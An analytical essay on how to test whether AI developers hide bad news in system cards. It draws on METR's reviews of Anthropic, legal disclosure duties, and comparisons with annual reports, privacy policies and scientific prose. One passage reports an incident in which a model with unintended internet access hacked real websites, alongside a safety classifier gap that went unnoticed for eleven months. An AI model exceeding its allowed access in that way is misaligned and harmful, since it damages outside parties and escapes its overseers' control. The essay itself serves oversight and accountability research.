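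Outside evaluators' findings are the closest thing to an audit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is bad news from an outside source, and it concerns the months when Anthropic was writing that progress was on trend.

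METR had already concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the earlier February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The risk could still have been very low, so an analyst should record poorly supported claims separately from bad news.

Evaluators see only what developers let them see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks inside the company. METR (2026) also wrote the summary of its own tests in the Mythos 5.2 card.

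| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part; it redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions |
| Review of the automated research section, November 5 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had done so |
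| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff | The same; it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Summary in the Mythos 5.2 card, November 9 | The model through its programming interface, and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit METR's draft; METR signed off on the final text |

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, and it is the main alternative to obfuscation as an explanation for missing specifics, so the analyst cannot treat a redaction as evidence of hidden bad news. But METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, which are the ones needed for the test. An evaluator's conclusion is most useful when the developer could not change it, so I would give the findings in the card's own METR section less weight than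 those in the separate reviews.

The last candidate is an incident that the developer discloses after publishing the card, since nobody can tune the card's wording to an event that has not come out yet. The August Risk Report describes two. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reader's notes on the document, describes an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which the model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a large review of past records after similar events at OpenAI.

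These cases also show a limit of the method, because writers cannot obscure something they don't know. A reassuring card from the months before the review is evidence of poor detection, not of obfuscation. An incident counts as bad news only if the developer knew about it when it wrote the card, which outsiders can rarely prove. Counting incidents would also penalise candour. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it did not have to, and the 186-page report somewhat improved his opinion of the company, assuming it had not left out the worst.

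A workable study would use regressions as its main measure, because they are the only kind of bad news common enough to count. It would then check whether the same developer's passages look worse on topics where an outside evaluator disagreed with the developer. Thresholds and incidents are too rare for statistics, but they suit case studies.

### Checking one reader's charge

Such a case study could examine a charge that Mowshowitz made in November 2026. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, part of the online summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a model will take harmful actions on its own and the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threat model on AI research. Mowshowitz objected to this decision under his heading about being gaslit, though he accepted the decisions on novel weapons and, tentatively,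 on misalignment. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that progress inside Anthropic was running at about 1.9 times its former speed.

Anthropic had given reasons for similar decisions earlier in the year. In the April card for Mythos Preview, it gave four, according to *Section 2* of the same online summary:

- It could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers.
- The measurement looked backward, so it reflected earlier models and not Mythos Preview.
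- Staff were about four times as productive with the model, but this did not make overall progress four times as fast.
- Early claims of large gains from AI did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

In July Anthropic added that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". That threshold covers only acceleration attributable to AI, whereas METR's figure measures the whole speed-up, whatever caused it.

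Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR put the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI's own contribution is:

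1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top. If the threshold is a doubling due to AI alone, METR's central figures fall short of it, though the interval is wide enough that a model may well have crossed it. If the threshold counts the whole speed-up, 1.9 is so close to two that the decision depends on rounding. Both Anthropic's decision and the objection to it were therefore defensible.

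On November 10, the day after publishing the card, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. An analyst should check whether the card mentions that expectation. If it doesn't, people who read only the card and people who read only the filing could reach opposite conclusions about whether the threshold was met.

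An analyst can check whether Anthropic's passage on automated research is vaguer than its other passages, though no readability test can show whether Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The passage should state the estimated speed-up with a range, the share due to AI, and the figure that would have crossed the threshold. The card's section on biological weapons is a good comparison, because Anthropic published it at the same time and has reasons for secrecy there too.

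The biology section gives unfavourable news in some detail. Graders estimated that, without the model, people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions in one exercise, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In the same exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, so the section would score well for giving figures but badly for explaining what would trigger the threshold.

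If the passage on automated research has fewer figures than the biology section, that gives some support to the obfuscation hypothesis. If it has as many figures but, like the biology section, gives no trigger point, it is more likely that Anthropic avoids committing to trigger points in general. That would still be a fault, but it would not depend on whether the news is bad.

The coder also has to decide how to treat METR's contribution to the card. It reports METR's observations from September 23, when METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR made these observations before finishing its longer assessment, and the text refers readers to that assessment for a fuller picture. The coder should count the longer assessment as a companion document and record its 1.9 estimate as published four days before the card.

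## Baselines a fair comparison needs

A long or vague passage is evidence of obfuscation only if an honest developer in the same position would have written something shorter or clearer. Analysts can't observe that honest version, so they have to estimate it from comparisons. For system cards, they can use five: the developer's own earlier cards, rivals' cards from the same months, the number of models and tests covered, the model's capability, and legal requirements. Research on annual reports, privacy policies and scientific papers shows how much documents can change for reasons other than obfuscation.

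### The developer's earlier cards

Comparing a developer's cards with each other removes differences in house style, such as Google's habit of publishing some of its safety research in separate papers. The comparison works best between releases of the same kind. Anthropic's September 2026 card covered an update to an existing model, so it is better compared with cards for other updates than with the June card that introduced the model.

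A developer's past cards also show how much its cards normally vary. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It ranks the change in writing between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 against 37 earlier three-year changes. The recent rise in average word length was larger than any of the 37.

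System cards don't have enough history for such a strong result. A developer with eight cards has only seven changes between consecutive cards, so the latest change would be the largest about one time in seven even if nothing unusual had happened. A developer that has been vague from the start will pass this test, because its latest card is no vaguer than the others.

### Rivals' cards from the same months

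Comparing a developer's cards with its rivals' helps account for events that affect every developer, such as a new testing method or a run of security incidents. The usual method is to subtract the rivals' change from the developer's. If the share of a developer's claims that are hedged rises by 12 percentage points in a year and its rivals' share rises by 9, only the remaining 3 points are specific to that developer.

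Subtracting the rivals' average change from a developer's own hides anything all developers do together. If they copy one another's vague wording, the difference will be close to zero even though readers are learning less, so the analyst should report the raw change as well. With so few rivals, one company can shift the average, so I would compare the developer with each rival separately before averaging.

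### The number of models and tests

A system card needs more pages when it covers more models or reports more tests. In an invented example, a developer's cards grow fivefold in two years.

| | First card | Later card | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 60 | 300 | 5 times |
| Evaluations reported | 30 | 120 | 4 times |
| Pages per evaluation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 times |

At the old rate of two pages each, 120 evaluations would fill 240 pages. The extra evaluations therefore account for 180 of the 240 added pages, and longer write-ups account for the other 60. Those 60 pages are the ones to investigate. If they contain sample sizes, human baselines and thresholds, they are useful to readers. If they are mostly about tests on which the model did worse and add few details, they fit the obfuscation hypothesis.

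The ratio depends on which pages the analyst counts. Suppose 20 pages of each card are introduction and appendices. Without them, pages per evaluation rise from 1.3 to 2.3, an increase of 75% instead of 25%. The analyst also needs a rule for counting evaluations, since a benchmark run in three languages could count as one or three.

More seriously, the developer decides how many tests to report. It can lower its pages per evaluation by adding easy benchmarks, and it can shorten the card by dropping a test that went badly. Adjusting for the number of tests would make that shorter card look justified, so the adjusted figures should appear next to a list of the tests dropped since the last card.

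### The model's capability

Developers have to test stronger models for dangers that weaker ones could not pose, so system cards should get longer as models improve. Honest hedging about a given danger should rise as models approach the threshold for posing it, then fall once they are well past it. A developer can say definitely that a weak model could not help anyone build a weapon, or that a much stronger one plainly could, but the evidence is most likely to be mixed near the threshold, as with the weapons judgments in Anthropic's September card.

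The measure of capability should come from an independent tester, because developers choose which benchmark scores to publish. Even with a good measure, the effects of capability and time are hard to separate, since each developer's best model is usually its newest. Comparing models of different strength released close together helps separate the two. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic had recent cards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Differences among those cards are more likely to reflect the models than changes in the company's habits over time.

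### Legal reporting duties

New laws can change what a card contains from one month to the next. Three dates matter most so far.

| Date | What changed | What to expect in system cards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU rules on general-purpose AI began to apply to new models | More on large-scale risks and on the developer's own use of the model |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 took effect | Standard items in every card, publication by release day, more reports on updates |
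| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission could start enforcing the EU rules | Fuller versions of what the EU rules already asked for |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, notes that New York's legislature had approved a similar bill, whose start date would be another break point. According to the National Law Review, the California law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

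Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a covered developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

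This law could affect nearly every measure of a card. The standard items will make cards more alike, so boilerplate should rise. Late cards should become rare. Developers may publish more short reports on updated models, which would lower the average length without removing anything from the cards for new models.

The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Lawyers might respond by adding phrases such as "we believe", even where the evidence is as strong as before. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A developer that used to omit such material without saying so could therefore look more secretive after January 2026, even though it had become more open.

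The European duties come through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The dates in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which notes that companies may also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

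Signatories write a Model Report on each such model and keep it up to date. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, another law firm's summary, they complete a full risk assessment before launch and again before they update the report. These reports go to regulators, so their effect on public cards is indirect. A developer might reuse the text in its card, or keep the detail for the regulator and publish less. The duty to update could also lead to more edits after release, widening the gap between the first and latest versions of a card.

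Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote the Code's requirement that a Model Report describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing and evaluating other models. They found that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should reveal about internal use. A developer that adds a rather vague section on internal use may therefore be trying to comply with a vague rule.

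Legal effects may be gradual. Under the Code, companies will often have to use at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing risk, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. As testing methods improve, cards could keep growing for years after the rule began. The analyst should therefore look for a change in the rate of growth after each date as well as a sudden jump.

The dates these duties took effect explain less about the length of Anthropic's cards than one might expect. The cards tripled in length between February and May 2025, before any of the duties applied, though the company may have been preparing for them. Its September 2026 card was a third shorter than its June card, even though the Commission had gained its enforcement powers in August.

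### How new rules lengthened annual reports

Accounting researchers have separated rule-driven growth in company reports from other growth. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) studied 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 American companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate and text carried over from the previous year both tripled, and reports became less specific and harder to read.

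The researchers first tested whether changes in the companies explained the trend. They controlled for size, debt, losses, number of business segments and other characteristics, and repeated the analysis on a constant set of companies. The trend remained, with reports growing by nearly 4% a year after the controls, or about 90% over the whole period.

They then used a topic model, software that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, to sort the text into 150 topics without predefined categories. They chose 150 partly by adding an unrelated word to each topic's word list and checking how often people could spot it.

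Three topics stood out, all of them linked to new rules.

| Topic | Rule | Growth in the median report |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value of assets | Accounting standard, required from late 2007 | 4,317 words |
| Internal controls | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, from 2004 | 2,216 words |
| Risk factors | Securities regulator's requirement, from 2005 | 2,093 words |

The next topic grew by only 590 words. Headings would not have shown this pattern, because companies spread each of the three topics across the report and all the main sections grew at roughly the same rate.

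Timing is the strongest evidence that the rules caused the growth. Text on fair value was almost absent before 2007 and jumped as companies adopted the standard. Text on internal controls rose to about 3,900 words in 2006, then fell to about 2,100 after the regulator allowed auditors to combine two reports into one. Increasing business complexity would not explain why companies cut that text in the same year.

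A comparison group supports the same conclusion. In 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which were not subject to the rules on internal controls and risk factors, those topics barely appeared and did not grow. Text on fair value did grow, but a similar international standard was introduced at about the same time.

The rules also led low-risk companies to write boilerplate. High-risk companies had often described their risks voluntarily before 2005. Low-risk companies added most of the new text after the requirement, and their text was more repetitive and contained fewer numbers. A developer whose model is far below every danger threshold may likewise respond to SB 53 with generic paragraphs about risks it has little to report on.

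Dyer and colleagues' conclusion that the three topics account for virtually all of the increase in length seems too strong, because they add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians for separate topics need not add up to the median for whole reports, which may explain some of the gap, but the evidence for the timing is firmer than the evidence for the total. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of the findings.

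Rules and obfuscation can operate together. As Li had found, companies that made a loss wrote longer and slightly denser reports. With the same controls, their reports were about 26% longer than other companies' and less specific. The rules explain much of why the typical report grew from year to year, but not why loss-making companies wrote more than others in the same year.

An analyst can apply this design to system cards by hand, marking each paragraph that answers a legal requirement, wherever it appears in the card. The analyst then calculates length, boilerplate and specificity with and without the marked paragraphs, and checks whether those paragraphs appeared around the relevant dates. Developers below the $500 million revenue line could be the comparison group for California's extra duties, though there may be very few of them. Any change that remains after removing the legally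 required text still needs an explanation.

### Privacy policies

Privacy policies are a second kind of company document that has grown under new laws. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), Amos, Acar and colleagues collected more than a million of them from the Internet Archive's saved pages of over 130,000 websites. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Between 2000 and 2019, the reading level rose from about the end of secondary school to university level.

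The largest burst of changes to privacy policies came in 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. In the first half of that year, policies that used the law's new phrases grew by an average of 136 lines, compared with 15 for the others. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 25 years of policies, also found that they became less readable, particularly when new regulations arrived.

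Longer privacy policies were not always more informative. The share of policies containing "may collect" rose by 22 percentage points from its lowest point to its highest, and the share containing "may include" rose by 24. Both phrases let a company avoid saying what it does. Amos and colleagues also compared the policies with other researchers' measurements of tracking on websites, and found that the policies consistently failed to mention common tracking technologies. But they cite a smaller study by Linden and colleagues in which policies became longer and generally more specific after the GDPR. The GDPR may have made companies more precise about the items it listed and vaguer about the rest.

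A fair comparison of system cards should measure specificity separately for topics that the law names and topics that it doesn't. It should also check the cards against outside evaluators' findings, because a policy's wording alone could not have revealed the missing trackers.

### Changes in scientific prose

System cards also follow the style of scientific writing, which has changed quickly since 2020. Kosch and colleagues measured the readability of the full text of CHI papers from 1982 to 2026. On a standard scale where higher scores mean easier reading, papers scored between 35 and 40 for the first 25 years, 32.3 in 2020 and 18.6 in 2026. Words became longer, while sentences became slightly shorter. If a system card is harder to read than one from 2022, the difference may only reflect the same change in the research papers its writers read.

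Hedging was much more stable. CHI papers had 98 hedges per 10,000 words in 1982 and 100 in 2026. The rate stayed between 93 and 107 in the years that Kosch and colleagues tabulated, and the change after 2023 was too small to distinguish from chance. Hedging is a better warning sign than readability because general drift in academic writing would not explain a large rise in system cards.

That stability does not hold everywhere. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied 638,937 abstracts from two preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before a chosen date and another after it:

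monthly average = starting level + old slope × months since the start + jump at the date + change in slope × months since the date

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, word length and reading difficulty rose faster in all four fields examined. The hedging trend turned downwards in AI, statistics and quantitative biology, and upwards in medicine.

The two studies disagree about hedging partly because Kosch and colleagues measured whole papers, while Hubarava and Ineichen measured abstracts, which are short and heavily edited. An analyst should therefore compare a card's summary with abstracts and its body with full papers. AI papers are the closest match in subject, and hedging in their abstracts has been declining, so a developer whose summaries contain as much hedging as they did in 2022 may have become more cautious than its field.

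A fair comparison has to use the same word list for both sets of text. CHI's rate of about 10 hedges per 1,000 words looks close to the 12 in Anthropic's September summary, but the two counts used different lists.

AI-assisted drafting could explain some of the shift towards longer words in papers and system cards, but neither study shows that it did. The change in CHI's vocabulary began in about 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Hubarava and Ineichen tested fake break dates before November 2022 and often found changes already under way, though the real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 checks. A test of January 2026 as a break point in system cards should include fake dates too. If July 2025 gives an equally large break, California's law is probably not the cause.

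An analyst also cannot reliably detect AI drafting from telltale words. The rate of "delve" in CHI papers rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. A 2024 list of such words would miss most AI-assisted text two years later. It is better to ask developers how they drafted their cards.

Standard notices can also create a false trend, as they did in the CHI papers. The publisher prints a permission notice on the first page, and the software extracted it far more often in some years than in others. Until Kosch and colleagues removed the notice, repeated phrasing appeared to fall for reasons unrelated to how the papers were written. Copyright lines and repeated headers in system cards need to be removed too.

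### The developer's own securities filing

A company's securities filing can cover the same facts as its system card, whereas rivals and researchers write about different facts. Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the American public, one day after publishing its November 2026 card. The S-1 is written for investors, and a misleading statement in it carries different legal risks.

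Anthropic's S-1 will probably be vaguer on average than its system card because of the kind of document it is. In the annual reports that Dyer and colleagues studied, risk factor text had a median of about 14 names, dates, sums and similar details per 1,000 words, compared with 54 in text unrelated to compliance. Anthropic would therefore deserve no credit for a card that was more specific than its S-1.

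Comparing the size of the gap across topics is more useful. If the card is more specific than the filing on weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment but less specific on automated AI research, the exception is worth investigating, since house style and genre should affect all four topics. An analyst can also list the facts in each document and look for those that appear in only one.

Filings are not neutral either. Rapid progress can attract investors and alarm regulators, so a company may have reasons to stress it in one document and play it down in the other. The method also works only for companies that publish filings, and one AI model may take up very little space in the annual report of a company the size of Alphabet or Microsoft.

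### What eight releases can show

Most developers have published too few cards for ordinary statistics. In another invented example, a developer has made eight releases, four of them with bad news, and an analyst records the percentage of hedged claims in each card.

| Releases | Hedged share of claims | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With bad news | 34%, 31%, 29%, 24% | 29.5% |
| Without bad news | 26%, 22%, 20%, 18% | 21.5% |

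A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. There are 70 ways to pick four releases out of eight, and the analyst calculates the gap for each. Only the real grouping and the one that swaps the 24% and 26% cards give a gap of eight points or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

If every card with bad news had contained more hedging than every card without it, the p-value would have been 1/70, or 0.014. That is the lowest possible value for these eight releases, however large the gap. An analyst who tests five measures and applies the usual correction needs a p-value of 0.01 or less on each, which these releases can't produce. With six releases, three of them with bad news, the lowest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05.

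The test also assumes that any four of the eight releases were equally likely to be the ones with bad news. That is doubtful, because a developer's cards are not independent. The same staff write them from the same template, and some sentences survive from card to card. If any two cards had a correlation of 0.5 on some measure, eight cards would pin down the developer's average only about as well as 1.8 unrelated ones:

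8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8

Drift over time is a bigger problem. Suppose hedging rises a little with every release because the testers are learning how uncertain their results are, and the four releases with bad news happen to be the latest four. Every card with bad news will then contain more hedging than every card without it, and the test will give a p-value of 1/70 even though the bad news had no effect.

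One remedy is to pair neighbouring releases, one with bad news and one without, and swap labels only within each pair. This makes the comparison fairer, but four pairs allow only 16 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/16 (about 0.06) or reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. Adding a second developer with four pairs of its own lowers the minimum to 1/256.

Comparisons within cards extract more information from the same documents. The analyst calculates one number per card, such as the specificity of passages on improved results minus that of passages on worse ones. If this difference has the predicted sign in all eight cards, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/256, or about 0.004. The hundreds of passages in a card should not be treated as independent observations, because the same people wrote them at the same time. Even a consistent result would describe one company's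 habits and might not apply to others.

A study of a single developer can realistically produce an exact description of what changed, a within-card comparison and a few close case studies. Testing whether developers in general hide bad news requires several developers and more years of cards.

### Fixing the study in advance

An analyst who chooses the measures after reading the cards can find evidence for almost any conclusion. Five measures, three ways of combining cards with companion documents, and two definitions of bad news make 30 possible analyses. If the analyses were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. These analyses overlap, so the real figure would be lower but still far above 5%.

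The analyst should write down the list of releases, the word lists, the coding rules and one main measure before collecting results. I would choose the within-card gap in specificity as the main measure and treat the other measures as supporting evidence. The analyst can use cards up to the end of 2025 to try out the lists and fix errors. The test itself should use cards the analyst has not yet read, ideally from future releases.

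To keep developers from avoiding the listed words, the analyst can post only the word list's checksum at the start and the list itself at the end. Anyone can then confirm that the list did not change in between.

The plan should also fix how to interpret each pattern, including those that would clear the developer.

| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Passages on worse results are less specific, even outside legally required text and at similar levels of capability | Supports obfuscation |
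| Cards are longer, but passages on good and bad results are equally specific | More tests explain most of the growth |
| Boilerplate rises at several developers soon after a legal date, mainly in required topics | New rules explain most of the change |
| Words get longer and reading gets harder, but hedging stays level | Matches the trend in scientific papers |
| Results change direction with the choice of baseline | No conclusion until more cards are available |
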